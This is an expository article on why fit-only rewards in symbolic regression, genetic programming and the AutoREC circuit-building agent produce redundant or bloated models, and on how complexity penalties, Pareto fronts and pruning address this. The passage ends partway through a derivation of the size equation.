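# Why reward-driven model search produces over-complex models, and how complexity penalties work

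## What does a reward leave out when it scores only fit?

Model search builds models automatically. A program proposes a candidate, scores it against data or a task, keeps or discards it, and proposes another. The candidate may be an equation, an electronic circuit, a physical theory or a piece of code. In ordinary curve fitting, a person chooses the form of the model, such as a straight line, and the computer looks only for the slope and intercept. A model search looks for the form as well, so it can add a term, replace addition with multiplication, or remove a branch.

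A well-studied case is symbolic regression, the search for a formula that describes a table of measurements. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, considers it an advantage that users no longer have to choose the formula's form in advance, since their choice is likely to be poor or wrong. But this freedom also allows formulas with unnecessary parts. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, lists pieces of a formula that don't affect its predictions, surplus parameters, and bloat, which is growth in size without a matching gain in accuracy. The way the search scores formulas explains much of this excess.

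### Propose, score, keep

In *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) mathematically analyze one of the simplest searches of this kind. It holds a single program, written as a tree with operators at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. In each round it copies the tree, makes one or more random edits to the copy (insertions, deletions or substitutions), and replaces the original if the copy scores no worse.

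Practical systems run much the same loop on many candidates at once. Genetic programming, the most common method, evolves a population of programs or formulas by selection, mutation and recombination. PySR, an open-source library for scientists, by default keeps forty populations of a thousand formulas each. It draws a few formulas at random from a population, usually picks the best, alters a copy, and replaces the population's oldest formula with it (Cranmer, 2023, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*). Proposals can also come from a language model instead of random changes, as in *EvoMO-SR* (2026), and in other work an agent learns by trial and error to assemble circuits.

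All these systems need a reward, a number that the search tries to raise. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward, which approximates it. The search uses a proxy because the true reward is, in practice, too complex to write down exactly. Designers usually choose a proxy that they can state easily. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes hand-written proxies as simpler specifications of a goal that people can rarely capture in full. For example, a physicist may want a formula that is correct, that a colleague can read, and that will still hold for next year's measurements. But the physicist can easily compute only fit, which is how closely the formula reproduces the measurements already in the table.

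Three measures of fit are common:

- Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the measured values yᵢ and the model's predictions f(xᵢ): MSE = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².
- Chi-squared divides each gap by the uncertainty σᵢ of that measurement before squaring, so that precise measurements count for more: χ² = Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / σᵢ².
- Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the data: log L = Σ log p(yᵢ | f(xᵢ)), for independent measurements.

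If the noise follows a bell curve of known width, log L equals −χ²/2 plus a constant, so the two rank models identically. Mean squared error gives the same ranking only when every measurement is equally uncertain. Desmond points out this condition, which many search programs assume holds.

All three formulas depend on the model only through its predictions, so two models that predict the same values get the same fit, even if one has three parts and the other has three hundred.

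### A straight line and two rivals

Suppose a quantity obeys y = 2x exactly, and the instrument adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. Measurements at x = 1, 2, …, 10 give 2.3, 3.5, 5.2, 8.6, 10.9, 11.6, 14.2, 14.9, 18.7 and 20.5. A search might find the true law, 2x, or 2x + 0.001x², or a ninth-degree polynomial that passes through all ten points.

The line has a mean squared error of 0.430, and adding 0.001x² lowers it to 0.422. The added term never contributes more than 0.1 over this range, a seventh of the noise. It lowers the error only because the last two readings happen to lie above the line, and the upward bend brings the curve slightly closer to them. Removing the term barely changes the model's behavior, so it is a redundant component. A clearer example is 2x + x − x, where the extra terms cancel and the fit is exactly that of 2x.

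The ninth-degree polynomial has zero error because a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass through any N points with distinct x values. Its chi-squared is also zero, whereas the true law would on average score about ten on ten points, so the polynomial fits more closely than the noise should allow. At x = 11, where the law gives 22, the polynomial predicts about −366. This is overfitting, in which a model uses its terms to reproduce the noise and predicts less accurately as a result. *Supervised Machine Learning*, a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that a model with more parameters can virtually always fit the data better, and that higher-order polynomials grow more extreme outside the range of the data.

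Some extra parts do improve a model, however. *Overfitting*, a chapter of the online textbook *All Models Are Wrong*, fits polynomials of degree one to nine to ten noisy points from the curve sin(1 + x²) and tests each on ten new points. The straight line has an error of 0.00147 on the points used for fitting and 0.00215 on the new ones. The cubic reduces these errors to 0.00029 and 0.00081. The ninth-degree polynomial has zero error on the fitted points but 0.00231 on the new ones, slightly worse than the line. With so few points, the ranking of the middle degrees means little, but the cubic's extra terms clearly belong in the model.

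Even the small square term could become necessary. If the true law is 2x + 0.001x² and the measurements run to x = 1000, the term contributes 1000 out of a total of 3000 there, and a model without it is badly wrong. Whether a component is redundant therefore depends on the range over which people will use the model and how much precision they need there.

Overfitting and redundancy also call for different tests. The standard protection against overfitting is to score the model on data not used to fit it, and the ninth-degree polynomial fails that test at the first new point. The test is much worse at detecting a redundant term. If the scientist took ten new readings at the same ten positions, the plain line would beat 2x + 0.001x² in only about 55 of 100 repetitions. Raising that to 98 would take around three thousand new readings. No amount of data would reveal the redundancy in 2x + x −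 x, because its predictions are correct.

### Why people want small models, and how they measure size

Parsimony means having no more components or parameters than the task requires. Judging it requires a complexity measure, a number that represents how complex a model is. The choice of measure should depend on why one wants a simple model, and people have several reasons.

A reward that scores only fit leaves out, among other things, how much a model helps people understand the data. Kepler found his third law, that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius, in thirty years of observations by Tycho Brahe, and it helped lead Newton to the law of gravitation. Cranmer concludes that the equation that gives the most insight is often not the most accurate one. By default, PySR measures complexity by counting every operator, variable and constant in the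 formula's tree, but users can substitute their own definition. Cranmer observes that a dilogarithm looks commonplace to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

Node count is a rough guide to readability. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues surveyed the public about random formulas and collected 334 responses. Some questions asked for a formula's output at given inputs, and others asked about a property, such as whether the formula stays bounded. The researchers used the answers and the respondents' confidence to fit a readability score in percentage points. Each additional variable or constant lowers the score by 0.2, each plain arithmetic operation by 0.7, and each operation such as a sine by 4.1, with a further 4.5 for each direct nesting of such operations. The score explains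 only about half of the variation in the answers, so the exact weights aren't very reliable, but the gap between an extra addition and a sine inside a cosine is large enough to take seriously.

Making a model easier to follow also helps its users less than one might expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) describe four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden, but its predictions were the same throughout. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no more likely to follow it when doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients were worse at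 correcting the model when it priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high, apparently because the detail overloaded them. Designers therefore cannot assume that a short formula will ensure that users catch a model's mistakes.

A second motive is prediction, where counting parts can mislead badly. Large neural networks often predict well with more parameters than data points. As engineers add parameters, the error on new data may fall, rise, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that a raw parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) instead estimated how many parameters a model effectively uses when it predicts on unseen inputs. With this measure, the second descent disappeared for decision trees, boosting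 and a form of linear regression, and the error curve was U-shaped again. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives an example with polynomials. Many settings of a high-order polynomial fit points on a straight line perfectly, but a mild preference for low-order terms is enough to select the line. The resulting model still has many coefficients, but it predicts as a straight line would, so anyone who cares only about prediction has no need to simplify it.

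A third reason to penalize complexity, which Lissovoi and Oliveto note, is that larger programs can take longer to run, be harder to interpret, and slow the search itself. Their example is code inside an "if" statement whose condition is never true. Such code adds almost nothing to the running time, so a measure based on running time would ignore it. But a person checking the program still has to read the code and work out that it never runs, and every edit the search makes inside it is wasted. A count of lines or nodes does include this code.

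Researchers tend to pick a complexity measure out of habit or convenience. Aldeia finds that they use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably but calculate them in different ways. Desmond calls the usual definitions largely arbitrary and mentions node counts, tree depth and degree of non-linearity. Even a single measure can give the same function two values. In a test Desmond reports, only two of six programs recovered a bell curve from 100,000 noise-free points. An exhaustive search, which tries every formula up to a certain size, found a seven-node form, while Operon, a genetic-programming system, found an eleven-node form with surplus parameters. A node count describes the formula as written, and the same function may have a shorter form that the search never reached.

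### Fit and size side by side

A search can avoid choosing between fit and simplicity too early by recording both. A model dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the candidates that no other candidate dominates. Complexity here is the number of nodes, with the ninth-degree polynomial written in its most compact nested form. For the ten measurements above, four candidates compare as follows.

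| Candidate | Nodes | Mean squared error | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 | 0.430 | Yes |
| 2x + x − x | 7 | 0.430 | No: 2x fits equally well with fewer nodes |
| 2x + 0.001x² | 9 | 0.422 | Yes |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 37 | 0 | Yes |

Many current programs, including *DeepPySR* (2026), return a front of this kind instead of a single winner. The front excludes 2x + x − x but keeps 2x + 0.001x², because any gain in fit, however small or accidental, is enough to keep a larger model on it. The front can also exclude the true law. Adding 2.014x, the best-fitting line through the origin, to the list pushes the true law off the front, because 2.014x has an error of 0.423 at three nodes. It also shrinks the advantage of the square term to about 0.001, so most of the term's apparent contribution was a slight correction to the slope.

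Someone still has to choose a model from the front, which doesn't determine how much extra error is acceptable for using fewer nodes. *EvoMO-SR* compares three rules for choosing: lowest error, fewest nodes, and the "knee", the point where the curve bends and further nodes begin to reduce error only slightly. On the ten measurements, the lowest-error rule selects the ninth-degree polynomial and the fewest-nodes rule selects the line, though it would select a constant if one were on the list.

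*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the designer would rank the outcomes. Here the designer would put 2x first, 2x + 0.001x² second and the ninth-degree polynomial last, and mean squared error reverses that order. Scoring on fresh data would correct the polynomial's rank. Between the other two formulas, the score depends on a couple of high readings at the end of the table. If those readings had been equally far below the line, 2x would have won, but still not because the other formula contains a part that does nothing. *A Better Multi-Objective GP-GOMEA* (2025) notes that a search for accuracy alone may favour larger and larger expressions as it runs. To make the reward count unnecessary parts against a formula, a designer has to work out how much to penalise each component, on what grounds, and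 how many components that the data do require the penalty will also remove.

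## What does the failure look like in a working system?

Model search can produce redundant components even when the reward penalizes complexity. *AutoREC* (Jaberi, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source platform for training agents that build electrical circuits to describe measurements on batteries, corroding metals and similar systems. The demonstration agent uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. Its reward includes a complexity penalty, but some of the finished circuits still contain parts with almost no effect, and the researchers acknowledge that the penalty was "not always sufficiently effective".

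They present the agent as an illustration of the software, so its faults don't show how well a better-tuned agent would do. But they generated their main test data from circuits they chose, so the agent's answers can be compared with the right ones.

### Circuits as models of a chemical cell

Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy tests a battery or electrode by applying a small alternating voltage or current and measuring the response at many frequencies. The response at each frequency gives an impedance, which extends the idea of resistance to alternating current. Impedance has a magnitude (the ratio of voltage to current) and a phase (how far one lags behind the other).

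Chemists interpret the resulting spectrum by finding an equivalent circuit, a network of simple electrical parts with the same impedance. One resistor might represent the electrolyte. A second resistor, in parallel with a capacitor, might represent a reaction at the electrode's surface, where charge collects. This parallel pair, a Randles-type element, appears as a semicircle in the usual plot of a spectrum.

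Real surfaces often behave only roughly like capacitors, so chemists also use a more flexible part, the constant-phase element. Its impedance is Z = 1/(Q(jω)ⁿ), where ω is the angular frequency, j is the imaginary unit, and n lies between 0 and 1. It is a capacitor at n = 1 and a Warburg element, which describes diffusion, at n = 0.5. The constant-phase element has two parameters, Q and n, while a capacitor has one. The difference between the two parts is hard to see in the data. *Is Unsupervised Machine Learning Sufficient to Decode the Complexities of Electrochemical Impedance* (2023) reports that two common methods for grouping spectra by shape did poorly at separating circuits that differ only in which of these parts they use.

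An extra circuit element matters because chemists read the circuit as a description of the cell. If it has three Randles-type elements, they will look for three processes. But circuits can overfit just as polynomials can. Zhang, Black and colleagues (2023) point out in *AutoEIS* that a circuit with enough elements will adequately fit even poor data.

### What the agent does, and what earns a reward

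AutoREC represents each circuit as a string of symbols. A plus sign joins two things in series, a slash joins them in parallel, and letters stand for parts, with R for a resistor and P for a constant-phase element. The string "+ R / R P" is a resistor in series with a Randles-type element. With each action, the agent replaces one symbol in the string with a different one, which can add or remove parts. For example, changing the slash to R leaves two resistors in series, and the last two symbols drop out of the circuit.

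The agent receives the current circuit and the target spectrum as input. A small neural network estimates the total future reward from each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the spectrum is part of the input, the trained agent can work on new measurements without retraining.

After each valid edit, the program finds the component values that best fit the spectrum and then assigns a reward. It measures fit by χ², and also by R², the share of the variation in the data that the circuit reproduces, calculated for three different representations of the spectrum. The rules are:

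- An invalid edit, such as removing the electrolyte's resistor or changing nothing, earns −0.5, and the circuit stays as it was.
- A valid circuit that doesn't yet fit well enough earns +0.01 if all three R² values exceed 0.5, −0.01 if they all exceed 0, and −0.02 otherwise.
- A circuit whose χ² falls below a threshold ends the episode and earns log₁₀(1/χ²) + log₁₀(1/(1 − R²)) + P, where R² is now the average of the three values.

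P is the complexity penalty, not the constant-phase element that P also stands for. It is negative here, and its magnitude grows with the number of elements and with how deeply parallel branches are nested.

AutoREC sets a separate threshold for each spectrum. It first fits the spectrum with a flexible standard model, which can reproduce any spectrum that obeys certain basic physical relations, then sets the threshold at a chosen offset from that model's χ². This way, a noisy measurement doesn't have to be fitted as precisely as a clean one.

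### What the agent returned

Jaberi and colleagues chose five reference circuits and generated 300 spectra from each, with different component values. They used 1,350 spectra for training and kept 150 for testing. The trained agent reached the required fit on nearly all of them. It recovered the exact reference circuit far less reliably, with rates ranging from 100% in one family of spectra to 0% in another.

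The agent's circuits also have more parameters than the references, but this isn't strong evidence of excess, because much of the difference comes from the parts available. The researchers gave this agent no ideal capacitors, so wherever the reference had a capacitor, it had to use a constant-phase element, which has one more parameter.

| Reference circuit, besides the first resistor | Parameters in the reference | After replacing each capacitor | Parameters in the agent's circuits |
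|---|---|---|---|
| One Randles-type element | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One Randles-type element and a Warburg element | 5 | 6, if it has one capacitor | 7 |
| Two Randles-type elements | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Two Randles-type elements and a Warburg element | 7 | 9, if it has two capacitors | 10 |
| Three Randles-type elements | 7 | 10 | 10 |

For the three families without a Warburg element, the swap from capacitors to constant-phase elements explains the whole increase in parameters. In the other two, one parameter may be left over. It could be redundant or needed to imitate diffusion, since AutoREC's standard symbols don't include a Warburg element. The parameter totals therefore give little or no evidence that the typical circuit is too large. A penalty on the number of elements would be unchanged by the swap, because a capacitor and a constant-phase element each count as one.

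The better evidence comes from individual circuits, which an earlier version of the paper describes most fully. For both families with a Warburg element, some of the agent's circuits have an extra branch inside a Randles-type element. Almost no current flows through this branch because it contains a resistor with a very large fitted value. For example, a 100-ohm resistor in parallel with a million-ohm resistor behaves like a resistor of 99.99 ohms. Another circuit, for the family with two Randles-type elements, has an extra constant-phase element that contributes very little at any frequency in the data. These parts are redundant in the same way as the small square term added to the straight line earlier. They show that the penalty did not prevent all redundant parts, but a few examples can't establish how often such parts remain.

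Low recovery rates aren't good evidence of redundancy either, because different circuits can have the same impedance. For example, one circuit has two parallel resistor-capacitor pairs connected in series, the first with 1 ohm and 1 farad and the second with 1 ohm and 3 farads. Another has a 0.75-farad capacitor in parallel with a branch made of a 1.6-ohm resistor in series with a parallel pair of 0.4 ohms and 6.25 farads. The two circuits have identical impedance at every frequency, so no impedance measurement can distinguish them.

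Both circuits contain two resistors and two capacitors, so a count of parts can't separate them either. AutoREC's penalty on nesting would favour the first, which may be reasonable for readability. But Jaberi and colleagues note that one arrangement may suggest processes that happen in sequence and the other processes at the same interface, so the penalty would choose between physical interpretations without physical evidence. If an agent returns the "wrong" circuit, that circuit still fits the data equally well and has no more parts.

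### How redundant parts could get past the penalty

Jaberi and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove P or change its strength, so its effect has to be inferred from the design. They also do not derive its size. In the earlier version of the paper, they tuned ten settings of the learning procedure, but the size of P was not one of them. The score they used for tuning gave one third of its weight to matching the reference circuit.

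The fit terms have no upper limit. Halving both χ² and 1 − R² adds about 0.6 to the final reward, however small the errors already are, and reducing both tenfold adds 2. The two terms also overlap. Both improve when the circuit fits the data more closely, so the reward largely counts the same improvement twice. Noise limits how far the errors can fall, but on clean simulated data a more elaborate circuit may keep reducing them.

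A logarithm also makes tiny discrepancies important. On the synthetic spectra, the agent's successful circuits had χ² below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. If χ² is an average of squared relative errors, the typical error is at most 0.4%. Adding a branch that shifts the impedance by a few tenths of a percent could then cut χ² substantially, even though a chemist would see no difference in the plot.

Something other than a weak penalty probably kept parts that do nothing in the circuit, however. Suppose a branch lowers χ² and 1 − R² by 1% each. It adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so even a very small penalty per element would make the circuit score higher without it.

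One possible cause is the rule that ends the episode at the first adequate circuit. Suppose the agent adds an unnecessary branch early on, and later brings χ² below the threshold by replacing a resistor elsewhere with a constant-phase element. The episode then ends before the agent can remove the branch. P still lowers the final reward, so the agent could learn over many episodes to avoid adding such branches. But with χ² at 10⁻⁵ and R² at 0.9999, the fit terms come to 9, and the agent would have to trace a slight reduction in that total back to an edit several steps earlier. The small intermediate rewards depend only on fit, so they don't penalize the branch when the agent adds it.

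The agent may also have failed to maximise its reward. Its value estimates are approximate, and longer circuits proved harder to learn. Many edits in AutoREC leave the circuit unchanged, and early in training the agent could repeat one of them for an entire episode. The researchers added a rule that detects such loops and temporarily restricts the agent to valid actions. Without it, the agent couldn't find well-fitting circuits for the two most complex families.

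A fairly quick test would help to separate these explanations. One could delete the redundant branch from each circuit that has one, refit the remaining values and recalculate the final reward. If the reward falls, the formula is at fault because it rewards the extra part. If it rises, the formula already gives the smaller circuit a higher score and the agent failed to find it, so better training or a few extra pruning steps might help more than a larger P.

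The threshold also affects model size. When Jaberi and colleagues varied it on measured battery spectra, a loose threshold let the agent stop at a single Randles-type element that missed the part of the spectrum due to diffusion. They warn that an overly strict threshold may encourage unnecessary elements. A designer may therefore need to adjust the threshold as well as P.

### Removing parts afterwards

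AutoREC already simplifies finished circuits by merging parts that are electrically equivalent to one part, such as two resistors in series, much as 2x + x − x can be rewritten as 2x. It can't remove a branch that has a negligible effect but can't be merged with other parts. For such branches, Jaberi and colleagues suggest pruning elements based on their contribution, adding more clean-up rules, or changing the reward. Pruning is probably the easiest of these to add, though it doesn't change which circuits the agent tends to build.

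AutoEIS, an older tool by some of the same researchers, shows how pruning can work. It runs an evolutionary search for circuits on each spectrum. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on a catalyst for splitting water, 13 circuits survived some basic physical checks. All 13 had R² above 0.999, but seven included inductors even though the data showed no sign of inductance.

AutoEIS examines such candidates with Bayesian inference. For each component, it starts with a broad range of plausible values (the prior) and calculates how the data narrow it. If the resulting range (the posterior) is as broad as the prior, the component could take almost any value without affecting the fit, so AutoEIS treats it as redundant. In one of the 13 circuits, it found a resistor and an inductor redundant. It then ranks the acceptable circuits by the widely applicable information criterion, which weighs fit against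 complexity. Lower scores are better.

These checks can disagree. An expert's circuit for the same catalyst had a second Randles-type element, which raised R² by 0.0012 and improved the criterion from −106.5 to −164.5, so the criterion favored the larger circuit. But the data determined one of its exponents poorly, and AutoEIS favored the smaller circuit. Zhang and colleagues discussed this with the experts and report a consensus that the second process would be too small to matter scientifically for this measurement.

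This care takes a lot of computing. Jaberi and colleagues ran AutoEIS on the 1,350 synthetic training spectra. It generally needed on the order of 10,000 seconds of processor time per spectrum, against less than 33 for the trained agent. AutoEIS returned at least one circuit for 96% of spectra in the simplest family but only 35% to 45% in the others, and the quality of fit varied widely. The comparison favours the agent because it had trained on these spectra, while AutoEIS got a single random start on each. It measures speed and fit but doesn't show which method gives more parsimonious circuits.

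### When the circuit is too small

On real measurements, the same agent often made the opposite mistake and produced circuits that were too simple. Its circuits were good for 19 of the 29 battery spectra (65.5%). According to the earlier version of the paper, its circuits for the other 10 reproduced one semicircle at best and missed the other main feature.

A spectrum from a device that converts carbon dioxide into useful gases gives a clearer example. Zhang and colleagues tested an expert's circuit for it with three Randles-type elements. The circuit had an R² of 0.9997, and the data determined the value of every component. A version with only two Randles-type elements fitted worse. AutoEIS's own search proposed three circuits for this spectrum and rejected them all. The one that the paper examines in detail had two redundant parts. The AutoREC agent returned a circuit simpler than the expert's,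 and Jaberi and colleagues count this as a limitation.

There are reasons to doubt that the complexity penalty was the main cause. The agent had learned to fit synthetic spectra from circuits with three Randles-type elements, so it could build circuits of that size. It also returned largely the same arrangement of parts for the battery, corrosion, water-splitting and carbon dioxide measurements, changing mainly the component values. The researchers point to the training data, which cover few spectra like these. A larger P would not help with that and might make it worse.

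The test for redundancy would not catch the error either, because it cannot detect a missing part. When Jaberi and colleagues applied Bayesian inference to the agent's carbon dioxide circuit, the data constrained all its parameters fairly tightly, and each part of the circuit contributed to its function.

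## Why does a search rewarded for fit keep adding parts?

When a reward measures only fit, models tend to grow for two reasons. The first is that an extra parameter lets a model fit the noise in its data slightly more closely, which raises its score. The second is how the search produces new candidates and decides which to keep. In genetic programming, programs can keep growing long after they reach a perfect score on noiseless data, when no extra part could improve the fit. AutoREC's agent sometimes finished with a branch that carried almost no current, even though its reward penalized the branch.

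### Useless parameters improve the fit

Two models are nested if the smaller one is a special case of the larger. For example, y = ax is y = ax + bx² with b fixed at zero. The larger model's best fit to the training data is never worse than the smaller model's, because b can always be set to zero. If the data contain noise, some nonzero value of b will almost always fit slightly better, even when the true value is zero.

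In 1938, the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out how much better. Suppose the smaller model is correct and the larger one has k extra, useless parameters. Give each model the parameter values that make the data most probable, and write L for the resulting likelihood. With enough data, the quantity

2(log L_large − log L_small)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, whose average is k. One useless parameter therefore raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average, and ten raise it by 10.

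| Useless parameters | Average rise in 2 log L | Rise exceeded in 5% of data sets | Factor by which the average rise multiplies the likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 | 148 |

A factor of 148 could be mistaken for strong evidence that the larger model is better, even though none of its ten extra parameters is useful.

The reason is easiest to see when the noise follows a bell curve of known width and the model's predictions are a weighted sum of fixed terms, as in a polynomial. The noise in N readings is a list of N numbers, or an arrow in N-dimensional space. Each extra parameter lets the predictions shift in one new direction, and fitting it cancels the part of the arrow that points that way. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, that part has an average squared length of 1. So each parameter lowers χ² by 1 on average and raises twice the log-likelihood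 by the same amount. In this case the result is exact for any number of readings.

The ten measurements of y = 2x from earlier show both sizes of gain. Adding a free square term to the best-fitting line, 2.014x, changes it to 1.947x + 0.0085x² and lowers χ² by 0.23, less than the average drop of 1. The ninth-degree polynomial has ten free coefficients, and it matches the true law when the coefficient of x is 2 and the rest are 0. Fitting all ten lowers χ² from the true law's 8.8 to zero, close to the expected drop of 10.

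A model search usually gains more than this from each useless term it adds, because it tries many terms and keeps the one that helps most. If it tries twenty useless terms on a large data set, and their effects on the fit are independent, the best one typically raises twice the log-likelihood by about 4.5. With a thousand terms, the figure is about 11.5. The gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of terms tried.

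*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on its training data. Part of the limit grows with a similar logarithm, that of the number of tree structures available to the search. Allowing larger trees makes that number grow quickly, so bloat may increase the risk of overfitting. But an upper limit doesn't show that any particular large tree predicts badly.

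Wilks's result also requires that the data can determine each parameter, and formulas often break this condition. For example, if the true value of c in a term c·sin(dx) is zero, d has no effect on the true law. The fitting procedure can then try many wavelengths until it finds one that happens to match the noise, so the gain usually exceeds the 2 expected from two useless parameters.

But noise can explain only a limited amount of growth. It doesn't explain why a search would produce 2x + x − x instead of 2x, which fits equally well. It also can't explain growth after a formula passes through every data point, because no further part can improve the fit. Yet genetic programming has produced trees with hundreds of millions of nodes for a problem with 48 data points.

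### Growth after a perfect score

In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) evolved programs to compute a six-input multiplexer, a logic function in which two of the inputs select which of the other four to output. A program's score was the number of correct answers on all 64 possible inputs, with no noise, so there was nothing to overfit. In one typical run, all 500 programs in the population had the maximum score of 64 by generation 312. The program trees kept growing anyway, and the run ended after 5,355 generations when one of them reached the limit of a million nodes.

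New programs in these runs came only from crossover. The computer copied one parent, picked a random branch in the copy, and replaced it with a random branch from another parent. It chose each parent by tournament, drawing seven programs at random and using the one with the highest score.

Many of these swaps are neutral, meaning they leave the program's score unchanged, so a reward for fit doesn't favor removing an inert branch. This explains why useless parts survive but not why they accumulate, since deleting them can be neutral too. Researchers have offered several explanations for why the search adds more parts than it removes.

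### There are more large programs than small ones

Langdon and Poli argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997) that programs grow because any given behavior has many more long versions than short ones. After a while, a search with a fixed score mostly finds programs that do as well as the ones it already has. If it chooses among these without regard to length, it will usually choose a long one.

A small example shows how lopsided the numbers are. Suppose programs can contain only x, plus and minus, and count each way of arranging them in a tree as a different program. The number of programs that compute 2x is then:

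| Nodes | Programs that compute 2x |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 15 |
| 11 | 420 |
| 15 | 15,015 |

A program drawn at random from the table would be a fifteen-node version 97% of the time, even with no preference for size.

Langdon and Poli compared runs in which fitness determined the parents with runs in which it didn't, and attributed the growth to selection on fitness. In a follow-up paper, they made the same argument for searches that change programs by mutation. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999), Langdon, Soule, Poli and colleagues found experimentally that the standard explanation at the time, that programs grow because of the need to protect them from damage, was incomplete. They suggested that bloat comes mainly from how fitness is distributed among possible programs, and that any search over models of variable length will generally produce it unless something biases the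 search against length.

The counting is hard to dispute, but a real search changes the programs it already has instead of drawing at random from all programs with the right behavior. How quickly it reaches the longer versions depends on which changes it makes.

### Inert code protects working code

The protection hypothesis starts from the observation that most changes affecting a working program make it worse. Suppose two programs have the same 100 useful nodes, but one also has 900 inert nodes. A randomly chosen crossover point will always fall in useful code in the small program, but only one time in ten in the large one. The large program's children, which inherit its inert code, are therefore more likely to work as well as it does and to become parents themselves.

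In the doctoral thesis *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (1998), Soule tested whether protection causes code growth, using three problems from different fields. Protection was definitely a cause but couldn't account for all of the growth.

Soule and Heckendorn (2002) then added a kind of mutation that changes a single node but not the program's size, and programs grew faster. Since these mutations can't add nodes, the most likely explanation is that they do more damage and so make inert code more valuable. The researchers considered this strong evidence that programs grow because inert code protects them from damage.

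*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reports a similar result on five real data sets. The trees were larger with 80% mutation and 20% crossover than with the rates reversed, although Banzhaf and Bakurov had expected more growth when crossover was common. They concluded that mutation was the more destructive of the two on these problems. This evidence is weaker than Soule and Heckendorn's, because the mutations replaced whole branches with new random ones. If the new branches were larger on average than the old ones, mutation would have enlarged the trees directly.

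Langdon measured protection more directly in multiplexer runs. Inert code in these runs usually sat beneath a subtree that gave the same output for every input. For example, a program can combine an input with its opposite using AND, which always gives 0. Larger subtrees can become constant in less obvious ways, and random changes inside them rarely alter the output. Over 500 generations of a typical run, 99.6% of children differed from their parent only in code below such a constant. About 0.4% of these children lost their perfect score, compared with about 40% of the few children with changes elsewhere.

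### Harmless cuts tend to be small

Soule proposed removal bias to explain the rest of the growth. It arises because inert code tends to lie near the tips of a tree, in small branches. When crossover removes a branch without doing damage, that branch is usually small, because a large one would probably contain something useful. The replacement can be any size, since nothing inserted into an inert region affects the output. So the children that keep their score have, on average, lost a small branch and received a larger one. If harmless cuts remove 4 nodes on average and the new branches average 10, these children grow by an average of 6 nodes, even though across all children crossover removes as much as it adds.

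In Soule's experiments, removal bias produced enough growth to account for what protection did not explain. Soule and Heckendorn later found that the child's fitness tended to fall more when crossover removed a larger branch, while the size of the added branch mattered much less. They took this as support for removal bias and as evidence against the idea that programs simply drift toward long versions because there are more of them. Their conclusion conflicts with *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, which Soule co-wrote.

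Langdon's data suggest that removal bias is real but fairly weak in long runs. In one run, 6,695 children scored lower than their parents, both of which had perfect scores. Of these children, 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied most of their code, 30% were larger, and 19% were the same size. But that parent was smaller than average in 90% of cases, and this difference was much bigger than the size change caused by crossover. The damaged children were small mainly because their parents were small, as expected if size gives protection.

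### Crossover makes many tiny programs

A more recent explanation, crossover bias, comes from Dignum and Poli (2007). Crossover doesn't change the average size of programs, but repeated swaps produce many very small programs and a few very large ones. The smallest programs usually can't solve the problem, so selection discards them and the average rises. For example, programs with 1, 1, 7 and 31 nodes have an average size of 10, and removing the two single-node programs raises the average to 19. Crossover then produces more tiny programs, and the process repeats.

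Banzhaf and Bakurov recount that Dignum and Poli modeled the distribution of sizes that crossover produces when every program has the same fitness, and that experiments confirmed the model. Langdon compared highly evolved populations with a related prediction for random crossover. The prediction was reasonably close for the most common sizes and matched the tails of the distribution, but groups of trees had more similar sizes than predicted. Langdon suggested that very weak selection was still affecting the population. Crossover bias also can't explain growth in searches that use only mutation.

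Banzhaf and Langdon (2002) had already shown that code can grow even in a very simple model. Each individual in their simulation was just a fitness value, a length of active code and a length of inactive code, with no actual program. Mutation changed the lengths without favoring growth. The effects they expected from selection on fitness and from protection both appeared. The model left out trees and crossover, so it couldn't test removal bias or crossover bias, which depend on them. But the results suggest that neither bias is necessary for bloat.

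Researchers have not agreed on a single theory. The evidence seems strongest for the protection explanation, since it comes from several kinds of experiment, but the explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies with the problem and the type of change. Researchers mainly disagree about how much of the growth occurs because large programs outnumber small ones.

### An equation for the average size

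Poli and McPhee derived an equation that limits what these explanations can claim. Write s for a program's size and f for its fitness, with higher values better. The expected change in average size from one generation to the next is

E[change in mean size] = Cov(s, f) / mean(f).

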